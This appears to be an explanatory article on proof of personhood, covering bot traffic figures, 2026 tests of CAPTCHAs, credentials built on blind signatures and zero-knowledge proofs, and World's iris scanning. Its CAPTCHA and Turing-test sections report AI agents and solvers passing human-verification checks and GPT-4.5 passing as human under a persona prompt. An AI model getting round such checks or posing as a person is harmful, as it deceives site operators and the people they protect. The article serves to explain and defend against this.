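# Proof of Personhood and Privacy Law: Telling Humans from AI Agents Online

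## Why websites want to know whether a visitor is a person

Proof of personhood is any method of showing a website that a real, distinct human is behind an account, ideally without revealing which human. An ordinary login shows only that someone or something knows the password, while a passport check also reveals the person's name. Services want proof of personhood when they limit something to one per person, such as a vote in an online poll, a free trial or a concert ticket. Readers of an online discussion may also want it, to know how many people are taking part. The methods range from picture puzzles to government documents and iris scans. Several of them collect sensitive information about people, so the subject involves privacy law as much as engineering.

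Suppose a city runs a web forum where residents vote on how to spend a neighbourhood budget, with one vote per account, and an account named wren84 signs up. The server receives a network address and a request from some program, usually a browser, along with that program's description of itself. As Porcelli (2026) points out in *Clear Human Web*, none of this shows whether a person is there. For most of the web's history, operators treated one address as one user. This rule was always crude, because a whole office can share an address. It falls hardest on people who share one for privacy, such as users of the anonymity network Tor, whom sites challenge most often.

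The program's description of itself is no more reliable. In 41% of the bot attacks covered by Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), the attacker used the Chrome browser to pass as ordinary traffic. The newest automated visitors are AI agents, programs that take an instruction in plain language and then click and type through a site, sometimes in the same browser a person would use. To the server, an agent that opens wren84 can look the same as a resident who does.

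### How much traffic is automated

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, announced in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* gives the split as roughly 58% automated to 42% human. Cloudflare's public dashboard, Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, measures the share of HTTP requests for HTML pages. An HTTP request is a program's message asking a server for a file, and an HTML page is the document itself, without its images and scripts. People still make 66% of all HTTP requests, according to heise online's *Bots uebernehmen Internet frueher als gedacht*, probably because a person's browser fetches dozens of extra files for each page, while many crawlers fetch only the text.

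Thales, a French technology group that sells security services, reports that bots made up 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before, and classed 40% of all traffic as bad bots (Williams, 2026, *Bots make up 53% of web traffic, Thales report says*). The 51%, 53% and 58% figures do not form a single trend. Such numbers disagree because no provider can see activity across the entire web and there is no standard way to measure it, according to the analyst Rudy Yang, quoted in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Both companies sell tools for handling bots, so they have a commercial interest in the counts, but they agree that the share of bots is rising.

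The percentages don't measure how many bots pose as people, because they also count search engine indexers and the crawlers that gather text to train AI models. By June 2026, training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Few of these crawlers are meant to do things reserved for people, such as voting on a neighbourhood budget. Some automated traffic also comes from agents answering people's questions. Sandi Besen, a research engineer at IBM, says in IBM's *The web's top user?* that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches.

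The forum worries more narrowly about people with several accounts. Meta's estimates are a better measure of that problem. Porcelli reports that Meta puts duplicate accounts, held by people who already have one, at about 10% of its monthly active users and false accounts at about 4%. Cloudflare (2026) made a related point in an April post on bot detection: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans."

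### What the 2026 tests of puzzle checks found

When an address was not enough, operators added a puzzle. A CAPTCHA asks the visitor to read warped letters, pick out the squares with traffic lights or drag a piece into place, on the assumption that only people can do this. Newer versions often show no puzzle and instead monitor the browser and session in the background to score how trustworthy the visitor seems. Three studies from 2026 tested how well these methods work.

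*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services on seven web pages built for the study and protected by four widely used products. Each service had 100 trials on every page it claimed to support, and each product's maker determined whether the results were valid. All seven services succeeded every time on reCAPTCHA v2, the familiar Google checkbox with its picture grid, as did the six that handle Cloudflare's Turnstile check. The only service that struggled was one of the two that handle hCaptcha, which succeeded 58% of the time on a hard setting.

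Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the visit without showing a puzzle, did much better. The services passed it between 0% and 63% of the time, and 23% on average. That is the study's most encouraging result for defenders, and v3 accounted for 67% of the protected sites that the team found in a crawl of some 350,000 landing pages. Ousat and colleagues are still pessimistic about it, because the score has to rely on signals that ordinary people can supply, and an attacker can obtain those signals too.

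These results matter because the services are cheap. They charge between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 solutions, so forty sign-ups on the city forum would cost an attacker at most 20 cents. Some services also employ human workers. When one of them solves the puzzle for wren84, the check correctly detects a human, but that person has nothing to do with the account.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that general-purpose AI agents are a weaker threat than the specialist services. Ousat and colleagues tested six off-the-shelf agents, with 20 attempts per page. One agent failed every time, another declined to fill in login forms, and only one consistently passed the scoring check. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models under more controlled conditions, using ten families of puzzle in a simulated browser. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages, 79% when clutter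 surrounded the puzzle and 62% on harder versions.

Then the team added a stricter rule for eight of the ten families: a right answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags fit a genuine solving process. Claude Opus 4.6's score on those families fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score by any model was 45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. So checking how a visitor solves a puzzle adds protection, but it is unclear how long that will last, because the eight models tested were those of early 2026. Attackers can also use whatever works best, which for now is the paid service.

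*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) tested a solver that learns from the puzzles it meets. The solver correctly sorted 85.4% of individual images across 16 kinds of object, though this is not its success rate on whole puzzles. In a simulated year, the defender altered the images each month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered every time. A live company with an engineering team would be harder to beat than the simulated defender, but the result suggests that a new puzzle design delays solvers only temporarily. Meanwhile, Porcelli notes that the puzzles have become harder for people.

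### Can a person tell by talking?

A moderator might try chatting with wren84. The classic form of this is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a three-party version with nearly 500 participants, in which a judge chats with a human and a machine side by side and must say which is the human. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in May 2026. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was told to play a particular human character, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

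Without those instructions the same model reached only 36%, but anyone who runs fake accounts can write them. The judges also had an advantage over forum users, because they knew that one of the two was a machine and had five minutes (fifteen in a repeat of the experiment) to work out which. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) found much the same in a Finnish test, although the test's designers had expected a small language and its culture to cause the model difficulty. Judges gave the right answer in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, and reached no decision in three. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to detect machines, but they are enough to show that a moderator could not rely on it.

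### One person, many accounts

Even if the forum could detect humans perfectly, one resident could still open forty accounts by hand and vote forty times. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many by running many accounts.

In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a central authority such attacks are always possible in practice. On the forum, with no outside body to certify who is who, the operator knows wren84 and a second account, finch21, only by the messages they send. One option is to test both accounts directly, by demanding work that a single party doesn't have the resources to do twice. An attacker with ten times the resources of an ordinary resident can then pass as ten residents. And unless every account takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can pass as wren84, then reuse the same resources to pass as finch21 and any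 number of other accounts.

A website can test accounts directly or let accepted accounts vouch for newcomers. Direct testing would work only if everyone had about equal resources and took the test at the same time, which no open website can arrange. With vouching, once enough fake accounts have been accepted, they can vouch for more fakes.

Douceur's result shows that duplicates can get in, but not how many or what resources they require. Later researchers tried to keep the number small without a central authority. SybilGuard, for example, examines the pattern of social ties between accounts. According to Porcelli, its designers conceded that a central body could easily control the problem by issuing each person one credential tied to a government-issued number. But they objected that a single body trusted worldwide is hard to establish, and that demands for sensitive information scare users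 away. Much of the argument over proof of personhood is still about those two objections.

### Four questions about one account

People who argue about bots often treat four questions as one, though the questions are easy to tell apart on the city forum. Suppose a resident named Maria opened the account wren84.

CAPTCHAs are meant to check whether a visitor is human, with the results described above. A reliable check would keep out programs that sign up by themselves, but it would not stop one person from having forty accounts.

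A forum may need to know whether a visitor is a person it has not already counted. Limiting each person to one vote depends on this, as does finding duplicate accounts on Meta's platforms. Someone has to compare a visitor such as Maria with everyone already enrolled, which engineers call a uniqueness check, but the forum need not end up with her name.

A bank needs to know which person a visitor is, but a forum that holds votes needs to know this only if it has to act against a particular person. Recording names beside votes also creates a list that can leak. Much of the technical work in the field tries to establish that a visitor is human and new to the site without revealing who they are. The best-known design of this kind is the personhood credential, a digital credential limited in number per person.

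A check at sign-up cannot show who or what is using the account months later. Someone who passed every check in March may have sold her login or lost it to a thief before a vote in June, or she may leave an agent to vote for her. Letting a program use an account is not always abuse, since someone who has a program book concert tickets at night is still the customer. An operator therefore has to decide whether it needs a person at the keyboard or only a person who is responsible for the account.

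### The legal words, in plain terms

Different questions call for different information about Maria, and the law follows the information. Four terms of data protection law come up constantly.

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The forum's note linking wren84 to Maria's email address is an obvious example, but a record without a name can also qualify if someone could trace it to her.

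Biometric data is personal data that software computes from a person's body or behaviour and that allows or confirms their unique identification. For example, the numbers a program derives from Maria's face to recognise it again are biometric data, whereas a holiday photograph of her is only personal data.

The data controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is legally responsible for that use. The city is the controller of the list of accounts. If the city sends Maria to a company that scans her eyes, and the company decides what to keep and for what purpose, the company is the controller of the scan.

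An impact assessment is a written analysis of risks that the law requires before high-risk processing starts. A company that scans first and writes the analysis afterwards has broken the rule, even if the analysis turns out well.

### Four views on what to do

Supporters of iris scanning argue that only biometrics can reliably show that Maria has not already enrolled somewhere in the world, whatever identity documents she has. Supporters of government identity reply that states have already counted their residents, so she could prove her personhood with a digital wallet on her phone, without a new scan. Others would limit how much any one visitor can do instead of trying to prove personhood, for instance with Private Access Control Tokens, anonymous tokens that Cloudflare and the makers of the main browsers are developing. Advocates of community vouching object to any single gatekeeper. They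 would let people who know Maria confirm that she is real, and have sites accept proof from many sources.

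## How a credential can prove personhood without naming the person

Steven Adler and colleagues proposed the personhood credential in August 2024 and revised the proposal in January 2025. The authors came from MIT, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies and universities, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with two of them. The proposal sets out what such a credential must do but leaves open who should issue it and how the issuer should check people.

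### What the proposal requires

An issuer, which could be a government office, a company or a charity, must aim to give each person only one credential, so it needs to check at enrolment that the person doesn't already have one. To help protect against theft and sale, the credential either expires soon or requires its holder to prove periodically that they are the person it was issued to.

The other requirement is unlinkability, which means nobody can trace two uses of the credential to the same person. Maria appears under a separate pseudonym at each site, and the sites cannot match those pseudonyms by pooling their records. The issuer does not learn where she uses the credential. This must all hold even if the issuer and the sites collude.

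Adler and colleagues also want issuers to store as little data as possible. An issuer that checks passports can record that someone has enrolled with Maria's passport number without recording which credential she received. But if she loses her phone, the issuer can't cancel her credential because it doesn't know which one is hers. Short expiry dates partly solve this, since the lost credential soon stops working and she can then renew.

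Maria enrols once, and enrolment has to include something that software cannot do. "AIs can't turn up at the DMV," co-author Tobin South told MIT News, referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. If she has a passport, she need not appear in person again, because it shows that she once did. She can then use the credential at any site that accepts it. The site learns that she holds a valid credential and, if she agrees, that she has not used it there before.

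The proposal favours several issuers, each with its own limit on credentials per person, as a compromise. If people could collect credentials freely, no issuer would have much power over them, but the credentials would not stop anyone from opening forty accounts. A single issuer could enforce the limit best, but people who distrusted it would have no alternative, and anyone who lost its credential would be shut out everywhere. Maria could hold one credential from each of three issuers, and a forum that accepts all three might count her three times. Adler and colleagues accept this because three accounts do far less damage than a hundred. A site can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

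### Signing a token without seeing it

Each credential has to be different, but the issuer must not be able to recognise it later. Identical credentials would hide Maria among the other holders, but *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, explains why they would fail. Digital items are easy to copy, so one stolen credential could supply any number of bots, and sites could not tell the copies from the original.

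The cryptographer David Chaum solved this in the 1980s with the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a message without seeing it. The best-known version uses RSA, in which the issuer publishes two numbers and keeps a third secret. In a toy example, the public numbers are 55 and 3, and the secret one is 27. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 55, so 216, which is 3 × 55 + 51, becomes 51. In this arithmetic, raising a number to the power 27 undoes cubing it.

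1. Maria's phone picks a token, 8, and a blinding factor, 3, and keeps both to itself.
2. The phone cubes the blinding factor to get 27 and multiplies by the token. The result is 216, which becomes 51, and the phone sends 51 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that Maria is entitled to a token. It then signs by raising 51 to the power 27, which gives 6, and returns the 6.
4. The phone divides 6 by the blinding factor 3. The answer, 2, is the issuer's signature on the token 8.
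5. Maria shows the forum the pair 8 and 2. The forum cubes 2, gets 8 and accepts the token.

Step 4 works because the issuer's secret power undoes the cubing in step 2. The phone gets back the signature on 8 multiplied by the uncubed blinding factor, which it can divide out. The forum needs only the public numbers to check the token, so it doesn't have to contact the issuer.

The issuer saw 51 and 6 and the forum sees 8 and 2, and they cannot match the two pairs even if they share their records. If Maria had picked the token 17 and the blinding factor 42, the issuer would also have seen 51 and returned 6, and her signature would have been 8, which cubes to 17. For every token that shares no factor with 55, exactly one blinding factor leads to 51, so the issuer cannot work out from 51 which of these tokens it signed.

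The toy version is not secure. Anyone can see that 55 is 5 times 11 and work out the secret 27, so real keys have at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 decimal digits. A cheat could also start with a signature, say 4, cube it, take the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 9, and present 9 as a token that the issuer never signed. The scheme in *RSA Blind Signatures*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, prevents this by signing a scrambled encoding of the token, so that working backwards from a signature doesn't produce a usable token.

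Maria could still present the same token twice, so the forum keeps a list of the tokens it has accepted. If many sites accept the same tokens, they need a shared list, or each token must name the site where it is valid. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) describes how Privacy Pass, a widely used standard for anonymous tokens, ties each token to a site. The phone puts the site's name and a date into the message before the issuer signs it blind, so the issuer doesn't see those either.

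Single-use tokens are simple, but Maria needs a new one for each use. Replacing the cookies that keep people logged in to Google would take thousands of tokens per user every day. Maria could use one token to open an account and then log in normally, but the site could link all her later visits.

### Proving membership without showing the key

Maria can reuse one credential with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The issuer keeps a public list with one key for each enrolled person, and each person's phone holds the matching secret. Maria has to prove that she knows the secret for one of the keys on the list, without revealing which key it is.

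Suppose the list has two people on it, Maria and Tomás. Each public key is 2 raised to the power of the person's secret, this time keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Maria's secret is 7, so her key is 13. Tomás's secret is 5, so his key is 9. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so only an exponent's remainder after division by 11 matters.

In a proof of this kind, the phone commits to some numbers, the site sends a random challenge, and the phone responds. Maria's phone can respond honestly for her own key, but it has to fake the proof for her neighbour's. It makes up his share of the challenge, 6, and his response, 1, and works backwards to the commitment that fits them, 16. For her own key, it picks a random number, 3, and commits to 2 cubed, which is 8. It sends both commitments to the site.

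The site now sends a random challenge, 10. The two shares have to add up to 10, and the phone has already fixed the neighbour's share at 6, so Maria's must be 4. Her response is her random number plus her share times her secret. That is 3 plus 28, or 31, which leaves 9. The site then holds these numbers:

| Key on the list | Commitment | Share of the challenge | Response | 2 to the power of the response | Commitment times key to the power of the share |
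|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns match in both rows and the shares add up to 10, so the site accepts. Someone who knew neither secret would have to make up both rows before seeing the challenge, and the shares would add up to the right number only one time in 11. Real systems use numbers so large that this guess has almost no chance of succeeding. Tomás could have produced the same table by faking Maria's row instead, so the site cannot tell which of the two is visiting.

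In practice, the phone computes the challenge from its own commitments, in a way that keeps it from controlling the result, so the whole proof fits in one message (Cloudflare, *Policy, privacy and post-quantum*, 2025). A table with a row for every enrolled person would be too long for a large list, so deployed designs use more compact proofs of membership.

Alternatively, the issuer can sign each person's credential, and the holder can prove in zero knowledge that the signature exists. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of credentials for identity wallets, describes two ways to do this. One uses special signatures designed to make the proofs efficient, and the other applies general-purpose proofs to the ordinary signatures that issuers already use. Kaviani and Setty (2025) showed that proofs about existing credentials can be fast. For a 1,920-byte credential, their system produced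 a 150-kilobyte proof in 212 milliseconds and checked it in 51, which is quick enough for a login.

### One code per site

With perfect unlinkability, Maria could prove forty times that she is on the list and open forty accounts on the forum. A nullifier solves this problem. It is a one-way code, fixed for each person and site, that lets the forum detect a second use without naming the person. World, an iris-scanning project, uses nullifiers for this purpose.

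The numbers above can also produce a nullifier. Each site gets a public base number computed from its name, and Maria's phone raises that number to the power of her secret, 7. If the city forum's base is 4, her nullifier there is 8. If a ticket shop's base is 18, her nullifier there is 6. If she tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone has to produce 8 again, so the forum refuses. If the numbers are of realistic size, the forum and the shop learn nothing by comparing her nullifiers.

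The phone must also prove in zero knowledge that it computed the code from the secret behind an enrolled key. Otherwise Maria could send a different number each time. The secret must stay on her phone, because anyone who knew it could work out her nullifier at every site. In *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), the station that enrols people receives only a scrambled form of the secret, so its operator cannot compute the codes.

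A nullifier lets one site recognise a returning visitor. The forum may want this, since it could then ban someone for abuse and refuse the same person under a new account name, without knowing who they are. Porcelli proposes blind-signed tokens for websites that should not recognise anyone from one session to the next, which means those sites cannot ban a person.

### Quotas

A strict limit of one use suits a vote but not an ordinary visit. To allow more uses, the designer includes a time period, called an epoch, and a counter when computing the code. If the forum lets each resident start three discussions a month, Maria's phone computes her code from her secret, the forum's name, the month and a counter that can be 1, 2 or 3. The phone proves that the counter is in that range without revealing it. In June she gets three codes that nobody can connect, and a fourth discussion would force her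 to repeat one. In July the codes change and she can start three more discussions.

Cloudflare describes a variant that limits traffic using a hidden counter in the credential. The counter goes down with each use. A limit of 1,000 requests an hour applies separately at each site.

When a site accepts several issuers, a person's total is at most the sum of the quotas. If issuer 1 allows k₁ uses per epoch, issuer 2 allows k₂ and so on, Porcelli shows that the number N of separate visitors one person can pretend to be on a site satisfies

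N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + …

The inequality depends on every issuer being honest and on the person enrolling only once with each. It also doesn't account for holders who sell or rent out their credentials, which lets someone else use up the quota.

### What a formal proof adds

Each of these tools has its own security argument, but a system that combines secure tools can still be insecure. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, set out to define what the complete system should achieve. They use an ideal functionality, a standard cryptographic method that describes an imaginary, perfectly trusted party doing the job. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage against it than against that party.

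For proof of personhood, the imaginary party would confirm that a participant is a person, stop one person from posing as many, and keep each person's activity in different contexts unlinkable. Choudhuri and colleagues construct protocols that meet these definitions, using zero-knowledge proofs and two types of credential. A personhood credential may also confirm an attribute such as age. People issue relationship credentials to each other as evidence of reputation and real-world contact.

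The framework assumes that a trusted authority issues personhood credentials. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action*, which describes a demonstration of the same two types of credential, lists companies, universities and communities as example issuers. Each issuer confirms only that the holder is unique among its own members, so someone who belongs to a university and works for a company could get a personhood credential from each. Relationship credentials may make a fake person less convincing, but they do not stop one person from holding several personhood credentials.

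### Leaks around the mathematics

The proofs hide Maria's identity within the messages her phone sends, but other parts of the exchange can give her away. The most obvious leak is her network address. If she visits the forum and the ticket shop from home, the two sites can link the visits by address, regardless of what her credential hides. Someone watching her connection can also see that she contacted an issuer and then a site. Porcelli's proposal relies on Tor to hide the address. The credential does not prevent browser tracking either.

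Timing can also connect the two stages. Cryptography Engineering considers a site that sends the visitor to get a fresh token. If the issuer signs something for Maria at 9:00:01 and the forum receives a new token at 9:00:02, the issuer and forum can together guess that it is hers. The risk is greatest where one company plays both roles, as Cloudflare does. Cloudflare handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, which probably makes the matching hard, but a quick check reported in the post gave mixed results. Matching would be much easier with a small issuer.

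The remedy is to collect tokens in advance, so that a token could belong to anyone who collected tokens in the same epoch. But Porcelli notes that a token Maria collected before choosing a site isn't tied to a particular site. A dishonest forum could take the token she has just used and enter another site in her place, if that site has not yet received the token.

An issuer can also mark Maria by signing her token with a key that it uses for nobody else. The blind signature still works as described, but the forum can verify her token only with that key, so the issuer can name her if it shares its records. The Privacy Pass architecture from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, lists inconsistent issuance among its privacy risks. Porcelli's remedy is a public list with one key per issuer for each epoch, and Maria's phone refuses any key that is not on the list.

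Even if an issuer uses its key honestly, the site learns which issuer vouched for the visitor, and this narrows down somewhat who the visitor could be. A credential from a small town's office reveals roughly where its holder lives. A large issuer hides each holder among more people, which is an argument against having too many small issuers.

Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Traces*, found a subtler way to mark people in credentials that don't use blind signatures. The digital identity wallet the European Union is developing gets ordinary signed credentials in batches and uses each one once, so that sites cannot match them. Researchers already knew that a dishonest issuer could keep a copy of everything it signed and ask the sites what they had received. One could argue that no issuer would do this because it would be laborious and hard to hide.

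The new attack removes both obstacles. The issuer chooses the values in each credential that are supposed to be random, and it can choose values that look random but carry a hidden mark. Any site that holds a short tracing key can then identify the user, and the issuer does not have to store the credentials. The user's phone cannot detect the mark. Single-use credentials are therefore not enough to prevent tracing if the issuer alone controls the randomness. Burmeister and colleagues also propose lightweight changes to issuance and prove that they counter such attacks.

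### The price of quantum-safe credentials

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other mathematics behind today's credentials, but some credentials would still protect privacy. In the blind signature example, 51 fits every possible token equally well, so no amount of computing power can recover which one Maria had. A quantum computer could, however, find the issuer's secret number and forge tokens for people who don't exist. Cloudflare says that some anonymous credential designs would keep their privacy against a quantum computer but lose their protection against forgery. The simple nullifier recipe above would not keep its privacy, because a computer that could recover secrets from public keys could calculate everyone's codes and identify who made past visits.

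Replacing the vulnerable parts takes substantial computation and data. Cloudflare built a prototype from a signature scheme and a proof system that should both resist quantum attack. With balanced settings, it produced a 112-kilobyte proof in 660 milliseconds. A faster setting took 300 milliseconds but produced a 173-kilobyte proof, and a slower one nearly halved that size but took 4.8 seconds. A 2,048-bit RSA signature is 256 bytes, so the balanced proof is more than 400 times as large.

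That may be acceptable when Maria opens an account once, but it is too slow for Cloudflare, which needs to check a stream of requests in real time. Its engineers looked for a direct substitute for the mathematics in current schemes. The leading candidate needs a trusted setup, in which someone creates the system's starting values honestly, and nobody knows how to do that for this candidate. The engineers concluded that quantum-safe credentials will need new designs. The European wallet will launch without quantum-safe protection, although the EU's plan calls for high-risk uses to switch to it as early as 2030.

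### What the issuer still has to get right

Cryptography can guarantee that Maria uses her credential within its limits, but not that she enrolled only once. Wang and colleagues examined how people can enroll twice even when every comparison is correct. In the system they studied, a station captures a person's face, searches an encrypted gallery of everyone enrolled, and adds the person if there is no match.

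A cheat could let the station search the gallery for their real face, then have a row of zeros stored in its place. The search correctly finds no match, but the gallery has no record of the person, who can enrol again. Someone could also start two enrolments at the same moment. Both searches run before either new entry is stored, so both correctly find no match. The computer that stores the gallery can cause the same failure by dropping an entry and reporting that it was saved.

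*BioBind* prevents these by tying the search, the stored entry and the credential to a single capture, and by rejecting an enrolment if the gallery has changed since the search. It still depends on the station to capture faces honestly and erase them afterwards, and on how well the software recognises faces. In tests on a database of volunteers who changed their appearance, 1.8% of attempts to enrol again went undetected.

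A dishonest issuer can do far more damage, because it can sign credentials for people who do not exist. Every site that trusts the issuer will accept them, and the unlinkability that protects Maria also prevents anyone from telling the fake credentials from the genuine ones. Porcelli's design handles this by removing the issuer's key from the public list, which also cancels the tokens of every real person the issuer enrolled.

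## The case for scanning irises

An issuer that wants to give each person only one credential has to recognise anyone who comes back for a second. World, an identity project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded, does this by photographing people's irises. The project was originally called Worldcoin, and its developer, Tools for Humanity, built a special camera for it called the Orb.

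Supporters argue that iris scans avoid the limits of identity documents. Maria might hold passports from two countries, or none, but she has only one pair of eyes. Even if she were a refugee without papers, an Orb could check whether she had enrolled before, without needing her name. It could also compare her with people from every country, whereas no government keeps a list that broad.

Faces would be easier to photograph than irises, but they are too alike. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the iris code, assumes that a good face recognition system wrongly matches two strangers once in 1,000 comparisons. Even a group of 38 people contains 703 possible pairs, so at that rate a false match somewhere in the group is more likely than not. Face recognition also fails to separate identical twins, whose irises differ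 as much as those of strangers.

India's identity programme, Aadhaar, enrolled about 1.4 billion people using iris scans and fingerprints. It compared each newcomer with everyone already enrolled so that nobody could collect subsidies twice. World wants to do the same without a government running the programme.

### One enrolment from start to finish

Maria first installs World's app, and her phone generates a secret key and a matching public one. She then visits an Orb, a shiny sphere that Fortune (2023) compared to a large grapefruit. A human operator is present, at least in the original design described in *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023), a post on the Cryptography Engineering blog.

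The Orb photographs her face and, in near-infrared light, both irises. It also runs tests meant to show that the eyes belong to a living person. These liveness checks are very important because an artificial eye that passed them would count as a new human.

Software inside the Orb then computes an iris code, a string of bits used to compare eyes. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from World's 2023 whitepaper, describes the steps. A program labels each pixel as iris, pupil, eyelash and so on, and rejects blurred images. It unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which removes differences in distance, pupil size and head tilt. Then it applies a small wave-shaped filter at each point of a grid. The filter's response has two parts, and the software records only the sign of each, which gives two bits per point and more than 10,000 in all. The signs change little with lighting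 or image noise, so two photographs of the same eye produce similar codes.

Two scans of the same eye never produce identical codes, so the software needs a measure of closeness and a cut-off. It uses the Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. For example, two ten-bit codes that differ in three places are 0.3 apart. Codes from different eyes match on about half their bits by chance, so they are about 0.5 apart, or about 0.45 once the software has tried several rotations and kept the best fit. In World's tests, scans of one eye from separate visits were typically about 0.2 apart.

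If no enrolled person's irises match Maria's closely enough, World accepts her public key and she has a World ID. The Orb encrypts the images, sends them to her phone and permanently deletes its own copies, according to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.

When the city forum later requests proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof and her nullifier for that site, so the forum never receives her iris code.

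### How several parties compare codes that none of them can read

The comparison is the most sensitive step because it uses every enrolled person's code. World uses multi-party computation, in which several parties each process a share of the data and none sees all of it.

A simplified version with three parties shows that this is possible. Each bit of a code is either 1 or −1, so multiplying two bits gives 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Suppose a stored bit is 1 and Maria's new bit is −1.

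1. To split the stored bit, a computer picks a random number, 4. It gives party 1 the value 1 + 4, party 2 the value 1 + 8 and party 3 the value 1 + 12, so they hold 5, 9 and 13.
2. The Orb splits Maria's bit in the same way with the random number 2. The parties receive 1, 3 and 5.
3. Each party multiplies its two numbers. The results are 5, 27 and 65.
4. Three times the first result, minus three times the second, plus the third, is 15 − 81 + 65, or −1. The bits disagree.

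The method works because each set of three numbers lies on a straight line that passes through the secret bit at position zero. The products lie on a curve that passes through the answer at position zero, and three points are enough to determine that curve. To compare whole codes, each party adds up its own products before the parties combine their results. If two n-bit codes give a total of T, they differ in (n − T)/2 places.

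Party 1 learns nothing from its 5, which could come from a bit of 1 with the random number 4 or a bit of −1 with the random number 6. Real systems keep only remainders, so that every value is equally likely. No computer, not even a quantum one, can learn more from that number alone. But any two of these parties could recover the bit by pooling their numbers, so it stays secret only while the operators keep their numbers separate.

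### From one company's server to four outside operators

In 2021, before World adopted this design, it stored a code it called an "IrisHash" in a database, Fortune (2021) reported. At the public launch in July 2023, Tools for Humanity still ran the comparison on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. The Orb deleted a person's images only if they chose "Without Data Storage", as The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* noted at the time. People who chose it might have to come back for another scan.

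World stored the iris images because it cannot convert old iris codes when it improves the algorithm that generates them, and has to recompute them from the images. The whitepaper offered several ways around this. World could keep the old list alongside the new one and check newcomers against both, or people could return to an Orb. People could also keep an encrypted copy of their images on their phones and upload them briefly for recalculation, an arrangement World calls Personal Custody.

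In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved its iris codes into a multi-party system and securely deleted the old system, including the codes stored there. This is the foundation's own account. The security firm Least Authority reviewed the software twice, and its *World* (2024) records that the second version used three parties instead of two and split the data differently.

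By May 2025 World had moved to its current system, anonymized multi-party computation (AMPC). The earlier version split the codes but not the masks, which record the bits obscured by an eyelid or eyelash. AMPC splits both, and the parties now reveal only whether two codes match, not how far apart they are, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The operators are the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean university KAIST and a research centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs a node. This may matter more to users than the improved mathematics, because the company that gains from each enrolment no longer holds the codes.

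World says the data are anonymous once they leave the Orb. Adrian Ludwig, then the chief architect of Tools for Humanity, said in Freethink's *How proof-of-human tech could save the internet* that an iris can become "a code that reveals no other information about you" beyond uniqueness. This does not settle whether a split code still counts as personal data in law.

### Eighteen million people, against a target of a billion

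World had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a Business Insider story. The count, which comes from the project itself, is up from 130,000 sign-ups in October 2021. But it is less than 2% of the billion people World originally set out to verify, and about one person in 450 worldwide. At that rate, a city of 100,000 would have about 220 residents with a World ID, so a city forum could hardly require one.

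The number of countries is less certain. In May 2024, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi party computation system* reported more than 10 million enrolments in over 160 countries, a figure that probably includes people who installed the app but never saw an Orb. Worldcoin had made about 1,500 Orbs by the 2023 launch.

Tools for Humanity, which employed more than 500 people, began laying off staff in June 2026. Ludwig had already left. InternetUA suggests that people are reluctant to hand over biometric data and are put off by the trip to an Orb. World is now trying to shorten that trip by offering to put Orbs inside client offices, Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*. World has also signed up partners such as Tinder, Shopify and DocuSign, and sells verification for video calls, banks and AI agents.

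Investors put $115 million into Tools for Humanity in 2023 and bought $135 million of WLD, the project's own digital currency, in May 2025. In July 2026 the World Foundation sold another $52.5 million of WLD in a round led by the investment firm Pantera Capital. The buyers cannot sell for 12 months, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). World has also attracted many users by offering free WLD to people who enrol, which raises questions about consent. The project therefore needed a uniqueness check to stop people from claiming the free tokens more than once.

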